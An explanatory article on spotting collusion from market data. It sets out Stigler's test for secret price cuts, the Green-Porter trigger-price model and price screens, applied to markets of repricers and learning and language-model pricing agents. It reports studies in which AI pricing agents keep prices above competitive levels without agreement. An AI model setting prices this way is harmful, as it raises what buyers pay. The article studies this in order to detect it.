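# Detecting Collusion Among AI Sellers from Market Data: Stigler's Test, the Green-Porter Model and Price Screens

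## What is a collusion screen, and what would it examine in a market of AI sellers?

A collusion screen is a statistical test that an outsider runs on market data to pick out markets or sellers worth investigating. Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level because each expects its rivals to punish undercutting. Firms that collude by agreement form a cartel. Most countries ban cartels, so members hide them. *Detecting Cartels* (Harrington, 2004) cites a survey in which the median price rise from collusion was around 25%.

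Economists designed screens for markets in which people set prices, but software now sets many prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped price about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. It also describes a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two competitors, margins rose 28% after both adopted pricing software, while stations without a local rival did not change their prices. This difference suggests collusion, because software that only tracked demand better should have helped the stations without rivals too.

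### Two sellers of the same cable

Suppose two shops on an online marketplace sell the same charging cable, which costs each shop $6. The shops choose their prices at the same time, and then buyers respond. If the lower price is p dollars, buyers take 50 × (12 − p) cables a day, all from the cheaper shop. If the prices tie, the shops split the sales. Economists call this price competition, or Bertrand competition.

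When both shops charge $9, buyers take 150 cables and the shops share a profit of $450 a day, $225 each. No other common price earns more in total, so a single owner of both shops would charge $9. This is the fully collusive price. But a shop that drops to $8.99 takes every customer and earns nearly all of the $450. The other shop's best response is $8.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is near $6, where a further cut would mean selling at a loss. That is the competitive price, the one that results when each seller maximises its profit in a single round.

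The competitive price does not always equal cost. When products differ a little, the more expensive shop keeps some of its customers, so competing sellers charge somewhat more than cost. Prices also stay above cost under quantity (Cournot) competition, in which each firm decides how much to bring to market and the price then falls until everything sells. If the two cable shops competed that way, each would bring 100 cables and the price would be $8 without any collusion. The same $8 would be supracompetitive (above the single-round competitive level) in a model where competition drives the price down to cost. Anyone who wants to measure collusion by how high prices are has to establish first which model fits the market.

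The $9 price could last because the shops compete again every day. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, works through the simplest case, in which both sellers understand that any undercutting will send the price back to the competitive level for good. Whether the $9 price lasts then depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a seller gives to a dollar of profit in the next period compared with a dollar now. If the interest rate per period is R, then δ = 1/(1 + R).

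A shop that sticks to $9 earns 225 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 225/(1 − δ). A shop that undercuts earns about $450 once and nothing afterwards. Sticking to $9 is at least as profitable if 225/(1 − δ) ≥ 450, or δ ≥ 1/2. With n sellers, each gets only 1/n of the collusive profit, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for three sellers and nine-tenths for ten. Because the threshold rises with the number of sellers, economists expect collusion mainly in markets with few sellers.

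A threshold of 1/2 is easy to meet if the other shop spots a price cut at once. Two sellers could then collude at any interest rate up to 100% per period, and if the period is a day, hardly any business is that impatient. If the other shop needs T days to notice, the cheat collects $450 a day for T days, and the condition for collusion to last becomes δᵀ ≥ 1/2. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that a new type of plug makes the cable worthless, which puts δ at about 0.99. Cheating is then more profitable than colluding if it can go unnoticed for 69 days. In this toy market the victim can hardly miss the cut, because it sells nothing. In a real market its sales only dip, which can happen for many other reasons.

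Colluding firms must be able to punish a cheat as well as detect one, and Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for the punishment. It must cost the cheat more than the cheating earned, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to carry it out. A return to the competitive price easily meets the second condition, because no firm gains by deviating from that price alone, but it may be too mild to deter cheating. A price war below that level hurts the cheat more, but it also hurts the punishers, so they need a long-run reason to go through with it.

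### High prices with and without collusion

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) begins with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together. A deal to do so would be an explicit agreement, the main target of antitrust law. Courts have read the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, as requiring one.

Tacit collusion is collusion without communication or agreement. Each merchant keeps its price up because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. The economics and the price buyers pay are the same as under explicit collusion, but the law treats the two very differently. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that tacit coordination is generally lawful, and so is high pricing by autonomous algorithms that never communicate.

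Prices can also be high without an agreement or a threat. Sometimes the form of competition alone explains them, as with the $8 cables. Algorithms can also produce high prices in less obvious ways. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two short-sighted firms that independently choose and update their pricing algorithms. The model rules out every channel through which they might collude, yet the market repeatedly returns to collusive price levels.

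*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two sellers can both earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue even when one of them cannot punish the other. In its model, one seller installs a "no-regret" learning algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. The second seller then draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever the first one does, so it has no way to punish the first. For one class of no-regret algorithms, there is a pairing in which neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm.

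This matters because many economists follow Harrington in reserving "collusion" for strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices up and punish it for cutting them. On this view, high prices without such a scheme come from sellers who have failed to optimise, and should not last among competent ones. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result is a direct counterexample, and they suggest the definition may have to widen. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) already uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome, though it warns against conflating the two ideas.

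The narrow sense of collusion is more useful for detection because an investigator can look for what happens after a seller undercuts the others. But *Learning to Charge More* shows that sellers using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method described below, can keep prices high without any punishment scheme, and a test for punishment would miss them.

### What a screen does

Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) is about how cartel members catch one another secretly cutting prices. Statistical screens for use by outsiders came later. Harrington, in *Cartel screening is for companies, law firms, and economic consultancies* (2021), wrote that they had emerged as a tool over the previous 15 years.

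A crude forerunner of the collusion screen began in 1961, when US federal agencies were first required to report identical bids on government contracts, on the theory that these might be a sign of conspiracy. *Executive Order 12430* (Reagan, 1983) abolished the requirement as ineffective. In the cable market, the two shops' prices match each other whether the shops collude or compete, which suggests one reason why matching prices are poor evidence of collusion.

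The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a background note for competition authorities, divides modern screens into two types, structural and behavioural. A structural screen looks for markets where a cartel is likely to form, such as those with few sellers, identical products and stable demand. A behavioural screen looks at what the firms do, such as setting prices that stop following costs. Harrington is sceptical of structural screens. Cartels are rare in most economies, so most markets that look ideal for one probably don't have one.

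Behavioural screens have had some successes, including one by accident. In the 1990s, the finance researchers William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. A dealer would quote 10 or 10¼ but not 10⅛. This turned out to be a collusive practice that raised dealers' profits by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

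A flag from a screen is only a reason to investigate. Harrington divides the work into three stages. Screening identifies suspicious conduct. In verification, investigators use data on costs and demand to test whether competition can explain that conduct or whether collusion fits better. Prosecution requires persuading a court, and in the United States economic evidence alone is not usually enough.

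Firms can fail a collusion screen without colluding. The economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye studied bids for highway maintenance contracts in three US states. If firms are competing, the parts of their bids not explained by factors such as distance from the site should be unrelated. Four of 23 pairs of firms failed this test. Three of those four pairs met in at most two or three auctions a year, hardly enough to make collusion worthwhile. One pair remained, but 23 tests at the 5% level would produce about one failure by chance alone.

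### Three kinds of automated seller

A rule-based repricer is software that changes a seller's prices by fixed rules. A typical rule might be to stay one cent below the cheapest rival but never go under $7. Two shops that both start at $9 with that rule would undercut each other a cent at a time until they reached $7, in about 200 steps. By contrast, a rule that matches the cheapest rival without going below it removes most of a rival's gain from undercutting as soon as it runs. *Institutional AI* (2026) infers from the spread of repricers on Amazon that a substantial part of the competition there is already between bots. Sellers can also use repricers to carry out a conventional price-fixing agreement. In a British case, a cartel of online poster sellers used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

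A learning algorithm works out its own rule from experience. It tries a price, observes the profit and adjusts, and it has to balance testing new prices against using the best one found so far. Most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, where the situation might be yesterday's prices. Bichler and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that real sellers use Q-learning widely, and it needs a great many rounds of training, so these experiments may be a poorer guide to actual shops than their fame suggests.

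A language-model seller uses a large language model to choose its price from market data and written instructions. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), researchers consider such agents plausible for real markets because they can start setting prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In simulations they can also price above the competitive level, though *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when the sellers differed in patience or access to data.

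Buyers may become automated as well. In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes "agentic commerce", in which AI agents handle some or all of a purchase. Such services had not yet reached the French market at the time, but AI agents there were already recommending products.

### What the marketplace log holds

A marketplace log is a platform's time-stamped record of offers, prices, sales and the identities of sellers and buyers. Much of it is private. When the European Commission objected to Amazon's use of other sellers' data, its press release *Antitrust* (2020) listed what Amazon could see and the public could not: units ordered and shipped, revenues, visits to each offer, shipping data, sellers' past performance and customers' claims. The offers themselves are public. Amazon has said that customers can still see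 all the other sellers' offers besides the ones it features, so a rival or a researcher can look them up too.

The table shows roughly who can see what. It separates the posted price, which the site displays, from the transaction price, which the buyer pays after discounts and negotiation.

| Field | Platform | Rival seller | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price and time of each change | Yes | Yes, by checking often | Yes, by checking often |
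| Seller's account name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer that the page features | Yes | As shown to that visitor | As shown to that visitor |
| Visits to an offer | Yes | Own offers at most | No |
| Units ordered and shipped | Yes | Own sales only | No |
| Transaction price | Yes, for deals made on the site | Own sales only | No |
| Buyer's identity | Yes | Own customers, if the platform shares it | No |
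| Returns and claims | Yes | Own sales only | No |

How often a researcher can check prices limits what a screen can examine. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that by 2018 the average product price on Amazon changed every ten minutes. At that pace, a researcher who collected prices once a day would record about one in every 144 prices.

The platform may also compete with its sellers. Amazon sells goods on its own marketplace, and the European Commission complained that other sellers' private data flowed into the systems that guided Amazon's retail offers. The Commission's *Antitrust* (2022) announced binding commitments that bar Amazon from using the data in this way.

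Even the full log omits the sellers' costs, the rules or instructions inside their pricing software, and any messages they exchange elsewhere, so two shops that rent the same repricer may look like independent businesses. The more immediate problem for outsiders is getting any data at all. The OECD names data availability and quality as one of the main obstacles to systematic screening, and several of the known successes are in public procurement, where the government, as the buyer, holds every bid. On a marketplace, only the platform can follow a customer from one seller to another, and the seller who lost the customer can't see where they went.

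## How did Stigler infer secret price cuts from the movement of customers?

In the cable example, a shop profits from undercutting its partner if the cut can go unnoticed for 69 days. Stigler wanted to know what makes such a delay long or short. He assumed that the sellers in a concentrated market want to collude, and argued that they often fail because each can gain by secretly cheating and the others may not have enough information to catch it.

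Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the colluders to six friends who play a dice game. Each puts in a dollar, and the player whose number comes up takes the pot. Even with a fair die, a player will go a round of six throws without a win about a third of the time, so one bad round proves little. If it happens in 400 rounds out of 1,000, something is probably wrong with the die.

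Suppose six sellers have agreed on a price, and 60 buyers each choose a seller at random every week and buy one unit. Each seller averages 10 sales a week, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of 2.9. If a rival's secret discount takes one sale a week from a seller, that seller needs about 33 weeks of records before the shortfall stands out from chance by two standard deviations. Meanwhile, the rival keeps its extra profit. If the seller reacts sooner, it may start a price war over a shortfall that was due to chance.

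### Why a cartel has to watch its customers

Stigler first considered stronger ways to stop cheating. The members of a cartel could fix each firm's share of the market, inspect one another's output and make any firm that sells too much compensate the rest, so that nobody would gain from a price cut. Legal cartels often worked this way. The members could also assign each buyer to one seller. But payments between firms and output records leave traces, and dividing up customers is an obvious breach of the Sherman Act. A cartel that wants to stay hidden usually has to agree on a price and then check that everyone charges it.

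That is hard to check. Stigler thought that even if firms opened their accounts to one another, they would get only limited assurance, and that they ultimately had to learn the price from the buyer. But buyers have reasons to mislead sellers. A buyer who gets a secret discount might tell the other sellers in the hope that they will match it, but will learn to keep quiet if the discount then disappears. Buyers also invent offers to see how sellers respond. The cheating seller can deny everything, blame a disobedient employee or hide the discount in another part of the deal.

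A cheating seller can profit from a secret price cut only by winning business it would not otherwise get. If a discount moves no customers, it was too small or nobody believed it. In Stigler's test, a seller that sees an improbably large shift of customers therefore infers that a rival is secretly cutting prices. Stigler even defined perfect collusion as a state in which "no buyer changes sellers voluntarily".

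Sellers may also hear about a rival's discount. If the probability of this is p for each discount, the chance that rivals hear about at least one of n discounts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, a cheat that gives a discount to 10 large customers has about a 10% chance of exposure. The chance rises to 63.4% with 100 customers and 99.996% with 1,000. Secret discounts therefore make sense only for large buyers, and Stigler excluded from his calculations any buyer who takes less than about 0.33% of a seller's output.

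The formula assumes that leaks are independent and that p is fixed. Stigler remarked that no one had yet invented a way to advertise a price cut to many customers without any rival finding out. Software that shows a discount to one buyer at a time comes closer to doing this than anything available in 1964.

### How much can a cheat take from one rival?

Stigler's main calculation concerns a seller's own regular customers. He assumes that all sellers are the same size and that all buyers are too. In an example with 10 sellers and 100 buyers, each seller has 10 regular customers, and a buyer returns to its usual seller with probability 0.9 when nobody is cheating.

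In each round of purchases, a seller then expects to lose one of its 10 customers, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95. Stigler assumes that the seller becomes suspicious at one standard deviation above the average, or 1.95 lost customers.

The seller then looks at where the departing customers went. With no cheating, they should spread evenly among the nine rivals. If 1.95 customers leave, each rival gets 0.22 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the seller again allows one standard deviation, a rival can take about 0.655 of a customer before it looks suspicious. An honest rival would have picked up 0.111 anyway, so the cheat's undetected gain is 0.544 of a customer, or 5.4% of its average sales of 10.

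For S sellers, N buyers and a probability r that a buyer returns, the same steps give the formula that Stigler called Criterion I:

gain per rival = [θ(1 − r) + √((S/N)(S − 2)(1 − r)(1 + θ))] / (S − 1)

Here θ = √((r/(1 − r)) × (S/N)), the standard deviation of a seller's lost customers divided by the expected number. The first term in the brackets comes from the allowance for losing more customers than usual, and the second from the allowance for one rival getting more than its share of those customers.

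The cheat can take 5.4% from each of nine rivals without being detected, or about 49% in all. The number of sellers matters in Stigler's theory because these small gains add up. With 100 buyers, the gain from each rival is nearly the same with three sellers (6.0%) as with 20 (5.5%). But the cheat has two rivals to take from in the first case and 19 in the second, so its total undetected gain rises from 12% to about 105%.

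The table gives Stigler's figures for the gain per rival in a market with 10 sellers.

| Number of buyers | 95% return | 90% return | 80% return | 70% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8% | 14.8% | 18.6% | 21.2% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

More buyers make cheating easier to detect, because chance movements tend to cancel out in a large group. Quadrupling the number of buyers roughly halves the gain a seller can make from undetected cheating. Loyal buyers also make cheating easier to detect, since a seller that rarely loses a customer will notice when several leave. Carlton and Peltzman conclude that buyers who want low prices should spread their orders around, because loyalty helps the cartel detect cheating. The benefit of spreading orders seems to shrink as buyers switch more. In Stigler's figures, the gain from undetected cheating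 rises by 1.7 points when the share of buyers who return falls from 90% to 80%, and by 1.1 points when it falls from 80% to 70%.

Large orders make secret price cuts harder to detect, which is the opposite of the effect of having many buyers. If Carlton and Peltzman's 60 buyers became 30 who each bought two units, average sales would be the same, but each buyer's choice would move two sales. A seller losing one sale a week would then need about 67 weeks of records, twice as many as before.

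A seller who acted on every signal from Stigler's test would falsely accuse a rival in about one round out of four. Stigler put the chance of an honest rival crossing both limits at about 10%, but a seller in the example watches nine rivals at once. Customers also come in whole numbers, so crossing the first limit means losing at least two. That happens by chance in about 26% of rounds, and any rival that receives one of those customers crosses the second limit. Requiring two standard deviations at each step would make false accusations rarer, but a cheat could then take 12.8% from each rival instead of 5.4%.

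Criterion I also requires the seller to know which rival its customers went to. Industrial suppliers with a few dozen known buyers can often find this out, but on an online marketplace only the platform can tell where customers went.

### Customers who stay, new customers and shared records

A cheat may use discounts to keep its own customers. Stigler's second source of evidence was therefore a seller whose customers leave less often than other sellers' customers do. No single rival could judge this, so he assumed that rivals share information and suspect a seller when its number of returning customers is more than two standard deviations above the expected number. With 10 customers per seller and a 90% return rate, a cheat could keep extra customers worth 19% of its sales before reaching that limit.

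The test can't catch anyone in that market. An honest seller expects to keep nine of its 10 customers and will keep all 10 about 35% of the time, so keeping all 10 is not good evidence of cheating. Stigler thought this evidence would seldom be useful, because the customers a cheat takes from a particular rival would reveal the cheating sooner.

New customers are more useful to watch. They have no usual seller, so if no one cheats, each seller should win about an equal share. If 10 new buyers a year join the 100 old ones, each of the 10 sellers expects one, and a cheat can win 1.9 more before passing the two-standard-deviation limit. That gain is 17.2% of the 11 buyers it would expect in total, 10 old and one new. With only one new buyer a year, the possible gain falls to 5.9%. Stigler concluded that once the number of new buyers reaches 10% of the number of old ones, a cheat can gain more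 from them than from its rivals' customers. This is true for any one rival's customers, but the cheat can gain more (49%) from the customers of all nine rivals together than from new buyers.

Pooling records makes the test much stronger. If nine sellers combine their data to watch the tenth, Stigler treats them as one large firm with 90 customers, which expects to lose nine, with a standard deviation of 2.85. Any customer who leaves the group must have gone to the tenth seller, so one standard deviation allows that seller only 2.85 extra customers, or 28.5% of its sales. It could have gained 49% if its nine rivals had not pooled their data. (Stigler's text gives 28.9%, but his table and formula give 28.5%.) However, pooling becomes expensive with many firms, and one of the firms sharing data may be the cheat.

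The same arithmetic applies to a merger, because a firm that has bought its rivals holds all their records. Stigler used this to argue for measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.17 for six equal sellers and rises to 0.33 if three of them merge. The US Department of Justice adopted it in its 1982 merger guidelines, and Carlton and Peltzman suspect it did so because the head of its antitrust division admired Stigler. They point out that Stigler had linked the index to how easily cheats are caught but had not shown that it predicts prices.

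Observing more rounds of purchases makes secret price cuts easier to detect, just as having more buyers does. If each round is independent of the last, 25 rounds with 100 buyers are as informative as one round with 2,500, and the undetected gain per rival falls from 5.4% to 0.9%. Stigler expected this to matter only where buyers purchase often.

### What happens with 100,000 buyers?

Stigler's table for Criterion I stops at 400 buyers, far fewer than a popular product has online. His formula gives an undetected gain of about 0.13% per rival for 100,000 buyers, again with 10 sellers and a 90% return rate, though this calculation is not in his paper. Each seller has 10,000 regular customers, and a rival that takes 14 more of a seller's customers than usual crosses the limit. The cheat's undetected gain from all nine rivals is about 1.2% of its sales, compared with 49% in the market with 100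 buyers.

Stigler would not have applied the formula to these buyers. Each takes 0.01% of a seller's output, about a thirtieth of the minimum Stigler set, and he excluded buyers this small because he expected news of their discounts to get out anyway.

The calculation also assumes that buyers decide independently, which is a poor description of a marketplace. If the site features a different offer, thousands of buyers may change sellers on the same day, and adding more buyers doesn't average that out. If the 100,000 buyers move in blocks of 1,000, they make only 100 independent decisions, and the undetected gain returns to 5.4%. Carlton and Peltzman note that swings in total demand cause a similar problem when a seller cannot tell whether everyone's sales have fallen or only its own.

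Even with many customers, a seller cannot easily spot cheating unless it knows what else could have made them switch. A platform can account for its own changes to the featured offer, but a seller who sees only its own orders may mistake the effect of such a change for a rival's discount.

### Who should pay the collusive price?

Stigler drew three predictions from the theory. One was that collusion should work better against small buyers than large ones, so small shops would pay the agreed price while chain stores and industrial customers got discounts.

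Collusion should also work better against buyers who truthfully report what sellers offered them. Stigler's example was a government that opens sealed bids in public and announces every bidder's price. This lets a cartel see at once which member broke the agreement, even though the procedure is meant to keep suppliers honest. To explain why governments nevertheless don't always pay collusive prices, Stigler suggested that they often buy too little of a product for a cartel to bother collecting the information.

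Lastly, collusion should be difficult where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction. A firm that commissions an office building may not need another for decades, so the losing builders have no record of the buyer's past loyalty to compare with. Unless the bidding is open, they can't tell whether the winner undercut the agreed price.

Carlton and Peltzman extend the point about truthful buyers to price transparency in general. An industrial buyer that wants to know what its competitors pay may not benefit from finding out. If buyers can easily learn these prices, sellers probably can too, and a secret discount doesn't stay secret for long. Carlton and Peltzman cite American railways and trucking companies, which once had to follow published rates. After deregulation, most freight moved at confidential, individually negotiated rates.

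By this reasoning, posted prices in an online marketplace help sellers collude, because every seller's software can read them. Stigler's test is needed only where the price a buyer pays can differ from the posted price.

### The evidence from steel and from the laboratory

Much of Stigler's evidence concerned the number of competitors. In 53 American cities in 1939, advertising rates, adjusted for circulation, were about 5% above average in cities with one evening newspaper and 5% below in cities with two. Among 345 radio stations, the price of a commercial was only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations. Across 17 industries, profits rose with concentration, though apparently only among the most concentrated. Any theory in which more firms means more competition would predict results like these. Carlton and Peltzman object that such tests don't address the paper's new claim,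 that prices depend on how easily sellers can detect a cut.

His steel data come closer to testing this claim. They compare what buyers paid with the list price for eight products in the second quarter of 1939. These are four of the eight.

| Product | Average discount | Standard deviation of prices | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-rolled strip | 8.8% | 9.8% | 0.055 |
| Hot-rolled sheets | 8.3% | 7.3% | 0.090 |
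| Structural shapes | 3.2% | 4.3% | 0.328 |
| Cold-finished bars | 0.9% | 3.4% | 0.096 |

Products with larger average discounts also had more varied prices. Stigler called the correlation almost perfect, and it is about 0.91 across the eight products. He read the spread of prices as a sign of poor information, which should allow more price cutting. But the two figures would tend to rise together anyway, because both are zero when every buyer pays the list price and both rise when some buyers get discounts.

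In Stigler's table, the more concentrated products tended to have smaller discounts, as his theory predicts, although he wrote the opposite. The correlation between discount and concentration is about −0.46, which is weak for eight products, and cold-finished bars had the smallest discount despite low concentration.

One detail from the government study behind these figures fits the theory better than the averages do. The study left out some very large customers in the car and container industries, and one big buyer of steel sheet refused to disclose its prices because it wanted to protect its suppliers. The buyer did report how much its prices had changed, and one had risen by nearly 50%, which suggested that it had been getting much larger discounts than smaller buyers had. Stigler would expect a large customer to get such discounts and to keep them secret.

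Stigler judged the evidence as a whole to be "fairly favorable" but not strong support, and hoped that lawsuits against makers of electrical equipment would make better tests possible.

Davis and Holt (1998) later tested the role of secrecy more directly in *Conspiracies and Secret Discounts in Laboratory Markets*, using experiments in which sellers could conspire. When everyone had to sell at the posted price, the conspirators almost always reached and kept prices close to the monopoly level. When they could offer secret discounts, prices tended to fall toward the competitive level, though less consistently if the sellers learned afterwards how much had been sold. That last result fits Stigler's account, because his test relies on sales figures.

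Feinberg and Snyder (2002), in *Collusion with secret price cuts*, varied what sellers knew about demand. Pairs of students chose among a collusive price, an undercutting price and a punishment price. If both chose the collusive price, each earned 75 cents. If one undercut, that student earned a dollar and the other earned nothing. In a later version, the students saw only their own earnings, and in two rounds demand vanished, so both earned nothing whatever they chose. One group learned after each of these rounds that demand had failed, but the other never did, so a student in that group who charged the collusive price and earned nothing could not tell whether demand had failed or the other student had undercut.

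The informed group chose the collusive price 68% of the time, the same as in an earlier game without demand failures. The uninformed group chose it 21% of the time, and its average earnings fell by a third from the earlier game. Feinberg and Snyder had chosen numbers that in theory still allowed the uninformed players to collude by punishing a suspected cheat for one round, and were surprised by how thoroughly collusion failed. The direction of the gap agrees with Stigler, but its size is uncertain because each group had only four pairs and the uninformed group had colluded less from the start.

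### When customers stay put

Stigler's method is meant for a cartel member, who knows there is an agreed price and wants to know whether anyone is breaking it. An outside investigator doesn't know whether there is an agreement at all. If customers suddenly move to one seller, that seller may be cheating on a cartel, or it may be an ordinary competitor with a better offer. An investigator who looked for large shifts of customers would therefore tend to find markets where collusion was failing or had never existed.

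Looking for markets without such shifts is not much better. Stigler noted that secret price cutting may be absent because the sellers are keeping to a collusive price or because they can't get more than a competitive one. Suppose 99 of every 100 buyers return to their usual seller because switching is a nuisance. The log would then show about one switch per 100 purchases whether the market was competitive or the sellers were all keeping to a collusive agreement.

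## What pattern of prices does the Green-Porter model predict?

A seller that relies on Stigler's test may start a price war over a chance shortfall in sales. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that colluding sellers may have to fight such price wars from time to time. In their model, the wars recur even though collusion is working and nobody has cheated.

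In the Green-Porter model, a successful cartel can produce prices that fall sharply, stay low for a while and then jump back. Economists had usually taken this pattern to mean that a cartel had broken down and re-formed, or that established firms were fighting off a newcomer. Some argued that the authorities had no need to intervene in such a market because competition was already defeating the colluders, but if the model is right, that advice could leave a successful cartel alone.

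### How the model works

Several firms sell an identical product. In each period, every firm chooses how much to produce without seeing what the others produce. The market price depends on total output and on a random demand shock, which the firms can't see either:

price = shock × p(total output)

Here p(total output) is the price buyers would pay in an average period. The shock averages 1 and is independent from one period to the next. All the firms see the resulting price. If the price is low, demand may have been weak, or a firm may have produced more than its share.

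The firms agree on a restricted output for each member, a trigger price and a length for price wars. They produce the restricted output until the price falls below the trigger, then all switch to their Cournot (competitive) outputs. They produce these for T − 1 periods, whatever happens to the price, and return to the restricted output in period T.

Let π_c be a firm's expected profit in a collusive period and π_w its expected profit in a period of war. As before, δ is the discount factor. G is the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a collusive period when every firm has kept to the agreement. The expected value of all a firm's present and future profits, V, is then

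V = π_c + (1 − G)δV + G[(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹)π_w + δᵀV]

The firm earns π_c now. With probability 1 − G it is in the same position next period, and with probability G it goes through a war first. Solving for V gives

V = π_w/(1 − δ) + (π_c − π_w)/[1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)G]

The first part, π_w/(1 − δ), is what the firm would earn if everyone competed forever. The rest is the gain from collusion, which shrinks as price wars become longer or more likely.

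A firm that produces more than its share earns more today but also makes a low price more likely. The start of a war reduces the value of its future profits by

L = (δ − δᵀ)(π_c − π_w)/[1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)G]

For collusion to last, the temptation and the risk must balance at the agreed output. If π′ is the profit from one more unit and G′ is the increase in the probability of war that this unit causes, the incentive condition is

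π′ = G′ × L

If π′ were larger, each firm would produce more than agreed, and if it were smaller, each would produce less than agreed to reduce the risk of a price war.

### An example with two firms

The numbers in this example are not from Green and Porter's paper. Two firms have no costs, and the expected price in dollars is 300 minus their total output. The discount factor is 0.95 and T = 11, so a price war lasts ten periods.

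| | Firm's output | Other firm's output | Expected price | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both collude | 75 | 75 | $150 | $11,250 |
| Price war | 100 | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Best one-period deviation | 112.5 | 75 | $112.50 | $12,656 |

Suppose bad luck alone sets off a price war in 2.5% of collusive periods. By the formula for L, a war then costs each firm about $8,000. A firm can gain at most $1,406 by deviating for one period, which is 17.6% of that cost. The threat of war therefore deters deviation only if deviating raises the probability of war by at least 17.6 percentage points, from 2.5% to about 20%.

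That should be easy, because such a large deviation cuts the expected price by a quarter. Small deviations are harder to deter. One extra unit earns a firm about $74 and lowers the expected price by only a dollar, but to be deterred it has to raise the probability of a price war by 0.9 percentage points, to 3.4%. Whether it does depends on how noisy the price is. If the shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of just under 4%, a trigger price of about $139 is enough. If the standard deviation is 10%, no trigger price will keep the firms at 75 units each when price wars last ten periods. The firms would need longer price wars or an agreement to produce more.

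Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, proved that a cartel of this kind generally does best by producing more than a monopolist would. Its best output never falls when demand becomes noisier or more firms join, and with very many firms it reaches the Cournot level. So even between price wars, the cartel's price is usually below the monopoly price. Ellison (2022) explained in a lecture at MIT that the cartel accepts this because profit is almost flat near the monopoly price, so a slightly lower price costs the members very little and makes cheating less tempting.

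In the example, a firm's profits are worth about $221,000 in total. They would be worth $225,000 if the firms could collude forever without price wars and $200,000 if they never colluded. The wars therefore cost each firm only about a sixth of what it could gain from collusion.

### Why do firms fight when nobody has cheated?

Each firm knows the others' costs and incentives, so it can work out that none of them gains by producing too much. When the price falls below the trigger, they therefore all conclude that demand was weak. In Stigler's test, by contrast, the seller comes to suspect a rival.

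The firms fight anyway because the threat of a price war deters cheating at other times. If they ignored a low price whenever they were confident that nobody had cheated, a firm could produce an extra unit without risking a war, and every firm would do it. Once a war starts, the firms keep to it because none gains by abandoning competitive conduct on its own.

This argument is weaker if the firms can talk. They all lose from the war and all know that no one cheated, so they have good reason to call it off. But if they expect to call it off, the threat of war no longer deters cheating. This problem is harder to dismiss because Green and Porter thought their scheme was complicated enough that it would probably need an explicit agreement. Firms that can agree on a trigger price can presumably also agree not to start a war when the price falls below it.

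If the firms set the trigger price so low that weak demand never pushed the price down to it, a little extra output usually wouldn't either, and small-scale cheating would be safe. To make that cheating risky, the firms have to accept some price wars caused by weak demand alone.

Without random shocks, firms could detect any cheating at once from their prices. The threat of a price war would then deter cheating so well that no war would occur, as in the simplest case described by Ivaldi and colleagues. Green and Porter pointed out that this makes collusion hard to identify from market data, since the investigator sees only a steady price. Noisy demand makes a cartel less profitable, but it also forces the members into price wars that outsiders can see.

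### What the price record looks like

If the probability of a war starting is G in each collusive period, a spell of collusion lasts 1/G periods on average. A war of T − 1 periods follows. The share of time spent colluding is therefore

(1/G) / (1/G + T − 1) = 1/[1 + (T − 1)G]

When G = 0.025 and T = 11, collusion lasts 40 periods on average and a price war lasts ten, so the firms collude 80% of the time. Green and Porter used these figures for a hypothetical industry whose trade association publishes prices every week. That industry would have about one ten-week price war a year.

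If the two firms in the example faced shocks of just under 4%, their weekly price would stay near $150 for most of the year. It would then dip below $139, drop to around $100 for ten weeks and jump back to $150. Over a long period, the standard deviation of the price would be about $21. If the firms always competed, the price would stay around $100 with a standard deviation of about $4. In this market, collusion makes the price higher on average and much less stable.

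An investigator would look for long stretches of high prices, each ending soon after an unusually low price and followed by a period of low prices. No change in costs or demand should explain the return to high prices. Green and Porter showed that, given enough data, the trigger price and the length of the price wars can be estimated from prices alone. But with one war a year, ten years of weekly prices contain only about ten wars from which to estimate them.

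The Green-Porter pattern has a sudden fall and a long stable period of high prices, so recurring price falls are not enough by themselves to identify it. In his lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, Ellison (2022) describes a study in which the economist Mike Noel recorded prices at 22 petrol stations in Toronto twice a day for 131 days. Prices jumped roughly once a week and sank gradually in between, with neither a sudden fall nor a long stable period of high prices.

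### Which markets fit the model?

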